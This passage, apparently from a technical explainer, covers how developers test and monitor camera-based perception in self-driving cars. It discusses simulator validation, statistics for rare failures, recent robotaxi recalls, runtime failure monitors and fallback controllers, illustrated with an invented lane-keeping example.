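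Simulation closes the loop. Developers can start the car near the lane edge, add a gust and let the model steer without risk to anyone. They can also repeat a run with true positions in place of the model's estimates, which shows whether perception caused a failure. The results depend on how realistic the images and the vehicle dynamics are. (Simulations that search deliberately for failures come up later under rare failures.)

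Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real onboard computer, and sometimes the real camera or steering motor, to a simulated car. They reveal delays and dropped frames that an ordinary simulation may leave out. Suppose the lane-keeping controller receives each estimate one step, or 0.1 seconds, late:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5·y(k−1) + w(k)

A deviation now causes a decaying oscillation instead of shrinking steadily. The worst-case gain rises from 2 to 3.33 for gusts and from 1 to 1.67 for perception errors, so the error budget falls from 0.30 m to

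(0.4 − 3.33 × 0.05) / 1.67 = 0.14 m

The worst case requires gusts and errors that change direction in time with the oscillation. The gain for a constant error is still 1. Even so, a model that met the original budget might not be safe with this delay.

In supervised operation, the model steers a real car while a trained driver stands ready to take over. This is the only stage that combines real images and real vehicle dynamics with the model's own influence on both. However, when the driver intervenes, developers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so a drive without a lane departure may still have included several near failures. Developers should record every intervention and simulate the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened. Early drives should take place on a closed track, where the car can also approach the lane edge safely.

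### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator can match reality in one respect and be wrong in another. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real car and compared them with accepted simulated trials. The real car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But its peak sideways acceleration was only 1.55 and 4.88 m/s², compared with 17.03 in simulation, and its body rolled about ten times as far as the simulated car's. The real car's lower speed explains part of the difference in acceleration, but not why the simulated car rolled less under larger forces. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. They ran the real tests only where the simulator predicted success, so they could not check whether its predictions of failure were correct.

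For a perception model, the images need checking too. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the vehicle's state. It compares the images, control commands and trajectories produced with this network to those produced with the original camera. All three comparisons are useful because a small difference between images can cause a large difference in steering. The safety proofs apply only to the loop with the substitute camera, and extending them to the real system remains future work.

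Developers of the lane-keeping car could check their simulator as follows:

1. Drive a real test route with accurate position measurements, including deliberate deviations on a closed track.
2. Recreate the same positions, headings, light and weather in the simulator.
3. Run the same perception model on both sets of images and compare the errors image by image, separately for each slice of the operational design domain.
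4. Check whether the largest errors match, whether they grow equally fast away from the lane centre, and whether they last equally long.
5. Let the model steer in both the simulator and the real car from the same starting positions, and compare the paths.

The duration of the errors in step 4 matters even if their sizes match. Independent errors typically move the car only about 58% as far as equally large errors that last many seconds. If real errors last that long, a simulator with independent errors would underestimate the car's typical deviation by about 40%.

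Developers can account for the remaining difference between the paths in step 5 by adding its limit to the simulated deviation. If the car strays at most 0.33 m from the centre in simulation, and the real path differs from the simulated one by at most 0.05 m, the real deviation is at most 0.38 m. The 0.05 m limit has to come from new drives and applies only under similar conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes a comparable check. It derives a safety guarantee from a model of perception built from sample runs, then tests the guarantee in the environment where the system will operate.

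## Why good coverage and stable estimates can miss rare failures

A lane model can fail in a condition that none of the tests contained, even if it meets its error budget in every bin of the ODD, gives similar results in every training run and steers well in closed loop.

### One frame in a million

Suppose one frame in a million shows the strips of wet tar that can look like lane lines in low sun. The lane model then always follows the tar and places the car 0.5 m too far to one side. The developers test the model on a million independent frames. The probability that none of them shows the misleading tar is

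(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

The developers then retrain the model ten times and test every version on the same frames. If the tar was missing from the first test, it is missing from all ten, and close agreement between the versions is evidence only about the conditions in those frames. The probability that ten separate sets of a million frames would all miss the tar is only about 1 in 22,000, so testing on new frames helps much more than retraining to find failures on tar.

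The ten versions probably also share the fault, since their training data contain few or no such images. Conventional software has a similar problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

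Counting bins does not reveal the gap either. If 1% of the frames show wet roads in low sun, that bin contains about 10,000 test images and counts as covered even if none shows tar.

The developers' claims may be correct. If the model exceeds its error bound only when it follows tar, its true bound coverage is 99.9999%, which means one bad frame in a million. At ten frames a second, a car records a million frames in about 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would record about 360 bad frames every day.

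### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails in a share p of independent trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. To claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers therefore need about

n = 3/p

trials without a failure. Statisticians often call this the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, and with two it is 6.3/p.

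The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p would fail at least once in 95% of such tests, not that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

| Claim | Failure-free testing required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in a million frames | 3 million frames | 83 hours at ten frames a second, if all frames were independent |
| Below 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 100 cars driving non-stop for 12.5 days |
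| Below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph for 12.5 years |
| Below 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 10,000 vehicles driving non-stop for 34 years |

### Butler and Finelli, Kalra and Paddock

The last row of the table resembles the problem Butler and Finelli (1993) examined in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Flight-control software may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single test computer would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

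Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modeling, extrapolates from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but it too requires an impractical amount of testing to establish such low failure rates. The second is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, which nobody can verify by experiment at such low rates.

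Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar statistics to road vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives the 275 million failure-free miles in the table. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a vehicle's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with a good chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. More frequent outcomes need far fewer miles. Reported injuries occur at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one are enough to show that a vehicle matches the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove a vehicle is safe by test driving alone before they release it.

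Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to examine how much that knowledge helps. If testers begin with no view on the failure rate and see no failure in t hours, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. A much stronger conclusion has to rest on strong beliefs held before the test.

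*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits Kalra and Paddock's questions in this way and finds that prior evidence can help substantially. For example, suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a car will practically never cause a death, and assign the other 10% to a death rate equal to that of human drivers. They then need about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure, a quarter of the original figure. But the 90% has to come from evidence other than driving, and nobody has an established way to justify such a number for a neural network.

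### Correlated errors, changing conditions and unlabelled factors

All these figures assume independent trials under constant conditions, and testers who notice every failure. The tar example also assumed that each bad frame occurs alone, so that the car can recover, but in practice the tar would stay in view for a while. Suppose each encounter lasts five seconds, or 50 frames, while the share of bad frames remains one in a million. Encounters then occur once every 50 million frames, and a continuous 28-hour recording has a 98% chance of containing none. Ruling out encounters at this rate takes about 4,200 hours of recording instead of 83. Each encounter is also far more dangerous than an isolated bad frame, because the car has no time to recover between errors.

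Failure rates also change over time. If the developers record 3 million independent frames in summer, when the sun is rarely low enough to make the tar misleading, the condition may occur in only one frame in 10 million. The test then has a 74% chance of missing it, in which case the rule puts the failure rate below one in a million. In winter, the condition might occur in one frame in 100,000, ten times that limit. Retraining can also make the estimate unreliable, because the old model's miles are only indirect evidence about the new one.

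Weighting each bin's breach rate by the bin's frequency corrects for a known change, such as more rain, but not for a change in a factor the developers have not labelled. If a second region has ten times as much tar on its roads, the failure rate inside the "wet road, low sun" bin rises tenfold, but the weights stay the same.

The testers may also overlook failures. If the labels or the safety driver reveal only one failure in five, the test needs 15/p trials without a recorded failure. Testers can miss a large error when the vehicle has no independent measurement of its position and the error does not cause a visible swerve.

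### Searching for failures in simulation

Ordinary driving seldom produces the conditions that lead to rare failures, so developers can search for those conditions deliberately. Some search methods estimate a failure rate, while others only return examples of failures.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for the difference. The developers supply a simulator, a definition of failure, the real probability of each condition and a second set of probabilities that favours difficult conditions. The method weights each failure by the ratio of its condition's real probability to its simulated one.

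If misleading tar appears in one real drive in a million and the developers put it in one simulated drive in ten, each simulated failure counts as 0.00001 of a real one. In 1,000 simulated drives, about 100 would fail, which gives the correct rate of one in a million with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million drives for the same precision.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around the vehicle being tested to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their method changed the behaviour of other vehicles rather than the camera images, so the speed-up does not apply to perception failures.

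The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. If tar is ten times as common as the developers assume, the calculated rate of tar failures is a tenth of the true rate. If they leave tar out of the simulator, the calculated rate is zero, and the result doesn't show that anything is missing.

#### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) used a search algorithm to find near mid-air collisions in simulations of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At each step of a simulation, the algorithm chooses the disturbances. It is rewarded for getting closer to a failure and penalized for unlikely choices, so it gradually learns the most probable way to make the system fail.

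If there is no wind and the perception errors are independent and normally distributed, the most probable way for the lane-keeping car to be pushed to its 0.4 m limit can be worked out by hand. It is a series of errors to the same side, each twice as large as the one before: 0.075 m, 0.15 m, 0.30 m and 0.60 m, with smaller ones earlier. Later errors are larger because the controller has less time to correct them.

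That series is an artefact of the assumed noise. If errors come from low sun and persist for several seconds, a steady error of slightly more than 0.4 m is a more plausible cause of failure. A search with the wrong error model can therefore direct developers to the wrong problem. The search can also return many variations of one failure and miss a different kind. It does not estimate how often the system fails overall.

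#### Subset simulation

Au and Beck (2001) developed subset simulation for structural engineering in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*. The method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones and needs a continuous measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the car's largest deviation from the lane centre.

The developers begin with 1,000 simulated drives under random conditions and keep the worst 100. Suppose the car strayed more than 0.12 m in all of these. They then make small random changes to the conditions in those drives, accepting only changes that keep the deviation above 0.12 m, until they bring the total back to 1,000. The worst 100 of these might exceed 0.18 m. Each round raises the threshold and multiplies the estimated probability of exceeding it by 0.1. If the threshold reaches 0.4 m in the sixth round,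 the estimated failure rate is about one in a million, after around 5,500 simulated drives.

The method works well when conditions worsen gradually, as with stronger gusts or thicker fog. It works less well for the tar, because the car may drive perfectly until the tar appears. The worst 100 drives in the first round would mostly contain wind and rain, so the search would then concentrate on those conditions.

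Stefani and colleagues cite a method by Höhndorf and others that combines subset simulation with vine copulas, which are statistical models of how operating conditions depend on each other. The copulas let the search skip implausible combinations of conditions but, as with bin counting, may exclude one that does occur. They also add work, because each pair of factors brings parameters that may need to be measured.

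#### Extreme-value extrapolation

Extreme-value methods need no simulator. They fit a curve to the largest errors in existing data and extend it to errors larger than any in the data. A common choice for errors above a threshold u is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(error > u + y) = P(error > u) · (1 + ξy/a)^(−1/ξ)

Here a sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly large errors become rare. At ξ = 0 the last factor becomes e^(−y/a).

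Suppose 100 of 10,000 independent test frames have errors above 0.15 m, and the fit gives a = 0.03 m and ξ = 0. The estimated share of errors above the 0.30 m budget is then 0.01 · e^(−5), or about 1 in 15,000. But with only 100 large errors, the 95% confidence interval for ξ runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. With a unchanged, the estimated share is 1 in 3,200 at ξ = 0.2 and zero at ξ = −0.2, so the data are compatible with a breach every five minutes or none at all.

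Extrapolation also assumes that the largest errors have the same causes as the moderately large ones. If errors of 0.15 to 0.25 m come from worn paint, for example, they can't be used to estimate how often the network will mistake tar for a lane line.

#### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures proves there are none only if the method covers every possible case, as some reachability analyses do within their assumed error bounds. Otherwise, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

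Developers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting faults. For example, they could add 20 different misleading road markings to the simulator and check how many the search finds. If it finds 19, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 78% of faults like the planted ones. Suppose that before the search they put the chance of an undiscovered fault of this kind at 50%. If the search finds no such fault, that chance falls to about 5% with a 95% detection rate, or 33% with a 50% detection rate. For a fault that the simulator cannot reproduce, the chance remains 50%.

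### Recalls over smoke and closed lanes

Recent robotaxi recalls show what kinds of situations testing has missed. The companies write the recall filings themselves and submit them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis in July 2026 because their software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June, an empty vehicle drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar event in its records. It released new software on 15 July.

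This filing suggests a perception failure, but Zoox left the cause field blank, so the vehicle may instead have detected the smoke and responded badly. A single event also gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times that rate. Zoox described a clearer perception failure in an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a stopped vehicle could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it.

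Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles is harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In the six April cases in Phoenix, the vehicles "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", which suggests a perception failure. In the seven May cases in the San Francisco Bay Area, vehicles drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says these vehicles gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation concerns planning and the second perception, and the software update addressed both.

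The 13 entries come from only three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Vehicles running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same road closure, so the entries are closer to three independent events than to 13. The true rate could plausibly be between half and 1.7 times the observed rate if there were 13 independent events, but between a fifth and almost three times the observed rate if there were only three.

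Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June, but the problem recurred. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the company's November filing, which lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, and three days later three more vehicles entered lanes closed off with cones. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If the amount of driving stayed the same and incidents were independent, Waymo would have needed about four weeks without an incident to show at 95% confidence that the update had at least halved the rate.

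California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy was to keep them off freeways, which narrowed their operational design domain (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that perception was at least part of the problem. He attributes the description to the California regulator but links to the recall filing.

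Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after one of its vehicles followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and then collided when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the remedy as a better response to manual commands. Cameras can't see through obstructions, so the main fault may lie in the vehicle's memory or decision-making while the officer was out of sight.

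In its May 2026 recall, Waymo states that its vehicles could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A smaller perception error would not have prevented the failure to stop.

### Crash rates from large fleets

Kalra and Paddock wrote when self-driving cars had covered few miles. Large fleets have since made some of the rates they discussed directly measurable, which is the strongest evidence that road driving can sometimes demonstrate safety. Rivers cites Waymo's claim from September 2026 that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

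An earlier analysis by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The size of the reduction was still uncertain, but chance alone was unlikely to explain it. The comparison also depends on the human benchmark, which has to cover similar roads and allow for crashes that drivers never report.

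These results are good evidence that a whole vehicle can be safer than a human driver on the roads where it operates, even though its perception model has undiscovered faults. Other sensors, cautious planning and other drivers' reactions can prevent a perception error from becoming a crash, so the crash rate does not measure how often the perception model fails.

Deaths are harder to measure. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles drove 200 miles a day (an assumed figure), the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about ten months, but it would need about 34 years to cover the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% lower death rate. A much larger improvement would take less driving to demonstrate, but a low death count could still be due to chance. A fleet that drove 300 million miles with one death would have a third of the human death rate, but human drivers would have a 16% chance of causing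 one death or none over the same distance.

The death rate for a single software version is even harder to estimate. If the company replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 38 million miles. Even if there were no deaths, we could conclude from the zero-failure rule only that the death rate is below about 8 per 100 million miles, which is seven times the human figure. Combining data from several versions gives a better estimate, but only if a new version is never much worse than the last.

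If a rare condition such as fog makes up 1% of the miles, showing that the system matches the human death rate in fog alone would take 27.5 billion miles in total, or 84 years for this fleet. No road fleet could drive enough to demonstrate aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, and a developer without a fleet cannot gather this evidence before release.

Crash statistics also leave out failures that happen to cause no crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in its November recall, so they would not have changed its crash rate, even though construction workers may have been in the closed lanes.

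## Detecting perception failures during operation

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the controller should still rely on the perception model. It can't measure the model's error directly, because that would require the car's true position, which the model is there to estimate. Monitors therefore use indirect signs of failure.

### What a monitor can check

The thresholds below are examples for the invented lane-keeping car.

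| Sign of failure | Signal | Threshold | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the ODD | Speed, location, time, rain sensor, light meter | The limits of the ODD, such as 100 km/h | All failures inside the ODD |
| Image unlike the training data | Brightness, contrast, or the distance between the network's features and those of training images | The value that 99% of training images stay below | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
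| Low confidence | The network's own score, or the spread between several networks' estimates | A spread of 0.10 m | Errors made with high confidence, and objects the network does not report at all |
| Disagreement between sensors or models | Difference between the camera's estimate and a second one | 0.20 m | Errors that both estimates share |
| Physically impossible change | Difference between the new estimate and the one predicted from the last | 0.15 m per step | Constant or slowly growing errors |

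The threshold for disagreement between the camera and a second sensor depends on the second sensor's accuracy. If that sensor is accurate to 0.10 m, a camera error above the budget of 0.30 m always produces a difference of more than 0.20 m, so a threshold of 0.20 m detects it. A harmless camera error of 0.15 m can also produce a difference above 0.20 m and trigger a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.40 m removes these false alarms, but camera errors of up to 0.50 m can then go undetected.

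The check for impossible changes compares each estimate with the previous one plus the steering correction. For the lane-keeping car, the difference is

y(k+1) − y(k) − u(k) = w(k) + e(k+1) − e(k)

The true position cancels out of the difference, and so does any constant error. A sudden error of 0.5 m gives a difference of at least 0.45 m and triggers the alarm. An error that grows by 0.10 m per step never gives a difference of more than 0.15 m, so it can reach 0.5 m in half a second without triggering it. The check is therefore weakest against a lasting bias, the type of error that does this car the most harm.

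The strips of wet tar from the previous section could pass all five checks. The road is inside the ODD, the image resembles thousands of other images of wet roads, and the network's confidence may be high because the tar has sharp edges. A second network trained on similar images would probably follow the tar too. If the strip leaves the lane line gradually, the estimate also changes slowly. A sensor that works differently, such as a satellite receiver with an accurate map, has the best chance of detecting the error.

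Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call a model's failures on familiar images in-distribution errors and note that it is rarely possible to understand their causes. A model can also work well on unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that familiar and unfamiliar objects can share a texture or shape, which makes them hard to tell apart.

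### EASA's monitoring objectives

Four objectives in EASA's guidance cover similar checks:

- EXP-04: the system can indicate the level of confidence in the model's output, based on measurements or a calculated uncertainty.
- EXP-05: the system can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06: the system can monitor whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits.
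- EXP-07: the system can monitor whether the confidence from EXP-04 is within the specified level.

Range and distribution need different checks under EXP-05, because one image can show that the fog is too dense, but it takes a long record to show that fog has become ten times as common as in the test data. Under a further objective, EXP-08, applicants should have the results of the last three checks recorded.

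A confident error on an ordinary image would pass the checks for EXP-05 and EXP-07. EXP-06 could help only if the applicant has an independent way to judge the output, because the system cannot measure its own error without the true value. None of the four objectives sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of failures and 5% of normal frames. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

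If perception fails on one frame in 100,000, the monitor will probably flag that frame, but with a 5% false-alarm rate it will also flag about 5,000 normal ones. Only about 1 alarm in 5,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 frames.

The detection rate of 95% is also hard to establish. By the zero-failure rule, the monitor would have to catch about 60 separate failures in a row to establish that rate with 95% confidence. At one failure in 100,000 frames, collecting 60 takes about 167 hours of driving, and somebody has to find the failures in the recordings. Developers can introduce failures deliberately instead, but the measured detection rate then applies only to the kinds of failure they introduced.

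### Filtering over time

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether false flags are independent from frame to frame. The last column of this table assumes that a false flag has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, perhaps because the same shadow is still in view. Each unbroken run of flagged frames counts as one alarm.

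| Flagged frames required | Added delay | Time between false alarms, independent frames | Time between false alarms, correlated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 0.2 seconds | 14 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 5 | 0.4 seconds | 94 hours | 24 seconds |

With independent frames, the filter almost solves the problem. With correlated frames, which are more realistic for video, it barely helps.

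Filtering also makes the monitor slower to detect real failures. If the monitor flags each bad frame with an independent probability of 95%, it has an 86% chance of flagging the first three in a row and a 77% chance of flagging the first five. A long failure gives it more chances, but the car may go out of bounds first. With no wind, consecutive errors of 0.5 m take the lane-keeping car out of bounds after 0.3 seconds. A five-frame filter raises the alarm too late, but a three-frame filter raises it at 0.2 seconds, just in time to replace the command that would take the car over the limit.

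### How early the warning has to come

Whether an alarm is early enough depends on the fallback, meaning what the vehicle does when it stops relying on the model:

warning needed before the failure = detection delay + fallback time − time until the last safe correction

When the lane-keeping car has errors of 0.5 m, it can correct safely only within 0.2 seconds of the first bad frame, and a three-frame filter uses all of that time. Assuming a driver needs ten seconds to take over, the monitor has to warn them ten seconds before the failure begins, which is 278 m earlier at 100 km/h.

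A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. From 100 km/h at 4 m/s², it stops after 6.9 seconds and 96 m. The car also has to stay in its lane while it brakes, and without steering corrections, gusts of 0.05 m per step can push it from the lane centre to the 0.4 m limit in 0.8 seconds. It therefore needs a second source of position that can take over immediately. Even that is not always enough, because if gusts are already holding the car 0.10 m off centre, the last safe correction comes after 0.1 seconds, before the three-frame filter has raised its alarm.

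Handing control to the driver is therefore suitable for gradual changes, such as fog that thickens over several minutes or a known tunnel ahead, but it does not protect against a sudden error.

### How monitors perform on driving and flight images

Researchers often score monitors by how well they distinguish one data set from another, which does not measure how many dangerous errors the monitors miss. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a more relevant method that penalises undetected errors and accounts for how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

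A monitor trained on examples of a detector's failures can identify new failures much better than methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared both approaches at identifying everyday photographs in which a detector had missed a person. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, so guessing scores 50%. Three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored between 52% and 54%, while the monitor trained on failures scored 92.9%.

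At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of people detected was 64.3% in all images and 84.5% in the images the trained monitor accepted. On six collections of unfamiliar images, including sketches and scenes in bad weather, the share rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. A monitor trained on known failures may therefore be much less useful for detecting new ones.

#### Lidar and camera recordings from real roads

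Results on real driving data are weaker. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a detector that finds road users in lidar scans. They counted a scan as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. This happened in 15% of 6,019 test scans. Their best monitor caught 95% of the failures when it also flagged 76% of the normal scans, and half of the failures when it flagged 24% of the normal scans.

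The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 43.6%. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scans with missed objects tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher top score.

Using several scans helped a little. In one version of the monitor, using eight scans spanning 3.5 seconds instead of a single scan reduced false alarms from 83% to 77%, with the detection rate held at 95%. Predicting failures 1.5 seconds ahead was almost as accurate as detecting current ones, but this may be partly because many failures last that long.

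In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) tested monitors on camera images from two driving data sets. The monitors missed between 3% and 46% of the images with detection failures, and the one with the best AUROC did not always miss the fewest. For one detector, their new monitor had the highest AUROC, 91%, but missed 21% of the failures at its chosen threshold. Two simpler monitors had an AUROC of 89% and missed only 6%. Developers should compare monitors at the threshold they intend to use.

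#### Runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together on a detector that finds runways during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the operational design domain (ODD). The second compared four image properties, including brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The third compared the detector's internal values with the values it produced during correct detections. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

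Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images with errors and 39% of those without. Errors remained in 17.7% of the accepted images, only slightly less than the 20.2% expected from rejecting the same number at random. Of the images rejected by the monitor of internal values, 38% had errors, compared with 21–22% for the other two monitors.

The researchers also added noise, blur and fog to the images. Under strong noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Under one moderate blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

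### Controllers that allow for perception failures

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle still has a safe way to respond. Three methods build the response into the controller.

#### Keeping a fallback plan ready

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then replans. The controller always makes two plans. The normal plan uses the perception model. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable without it, such as speed, and ends in a state that is safe without perception, such as standing still. Both plans start with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the vehicle can continue with the fallback plan it already has.

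This changes how the vehicle behaves before anything goes wrong. A simulated drone that had to cross a road slowed down on the near side until it had a plan for landing safely on the far side.

The main test was an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. Its perception model had been trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test runs could include rain or snow. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. The researchers used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from 100 runs, then tested it on 900 more. With the permitted rate of missed failures set at 10%, they observed no runway departures. Over 80% of the runs the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

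The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs have the same mix of conditions as later operation and that the fallback measurements are always correct. To limit missed failures to 5%, the method also needs at least 20 calibration runs in which perception failed. In a simulator, developers can cause failures deliberately, for example by adding rain, but only the kinds they already know about. If they instead wait for failures to occur, and only one run in 1,000 has one, they need about 20,000 runs.

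#### Adapting the safety margin

*ATOM-CBF* widens the safety margin of a barrier function when the input seems unfamiliar. On calibration data, it finds the largest ratio of perception error to an uncertainty score. During operation, it multiplies that ratio by the current score to set the margin. For example, if the ratio is 2 m per unit, a score of 0.05 gives a margin of 0.10 m and a score of 0.15 gives 0.30 m.

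In one simulation, a small car used lidar to avoid obstacles. Its perception model had trained on small round obstacles, and the tests used much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each controller drove 1,000 runs:

| Safety filter | Collided | Got stuck | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 18.0% | 18.4% | 63.6% |
| Adaptive margin, uncertainty from one network | 0% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
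| Adaptive margin, uncertainty from several networks | 0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |

In another simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera approached a cube in fog-like light while its basic controller steered it toward a collision. The robot hit the cube in 97% of trials with the ordinary filter and in none of 100 trials with either adaptive filter.

These results are encouraging, but they do not prove safety. The theory assumes that the margin covers the error, but in the car simulation the single network's margin covered the true distance error in only 21% of cases, so the theory does not explain why there were no collisions. The method also relies on the uncertainty score rising when perception gets worse, but a confident error produces a low score and therefore a small margin.

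The researchers avoided this problem without solving it. They left data points with unusual uncertainty scores out of the calibration, because a confident error (a noticeable error with a score near zero) would make the ratio extremely large. When they kept nearly all the points, the car still had no collisions, but it got stuck in 71.7% of runs instead of 3.9%.

#### Acting on the riskiest possible state

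The correction method of Miao and colleagues needs no alarm because it acts on the riskiest possible state at every step. The cruise-control test described earlier had 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With true positions, the car was safe in all 54. With the perception networks' estimates and no correction, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The method corrected 33 of the 45 failures.

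How well the correction worked depended heavily on the controller. It succeeded in all 15 failed scenarios with one controller, in 12 of 15 with another and in only 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same perception networks. On separate test data, the sets of possible states contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the safety proof requires 100%.

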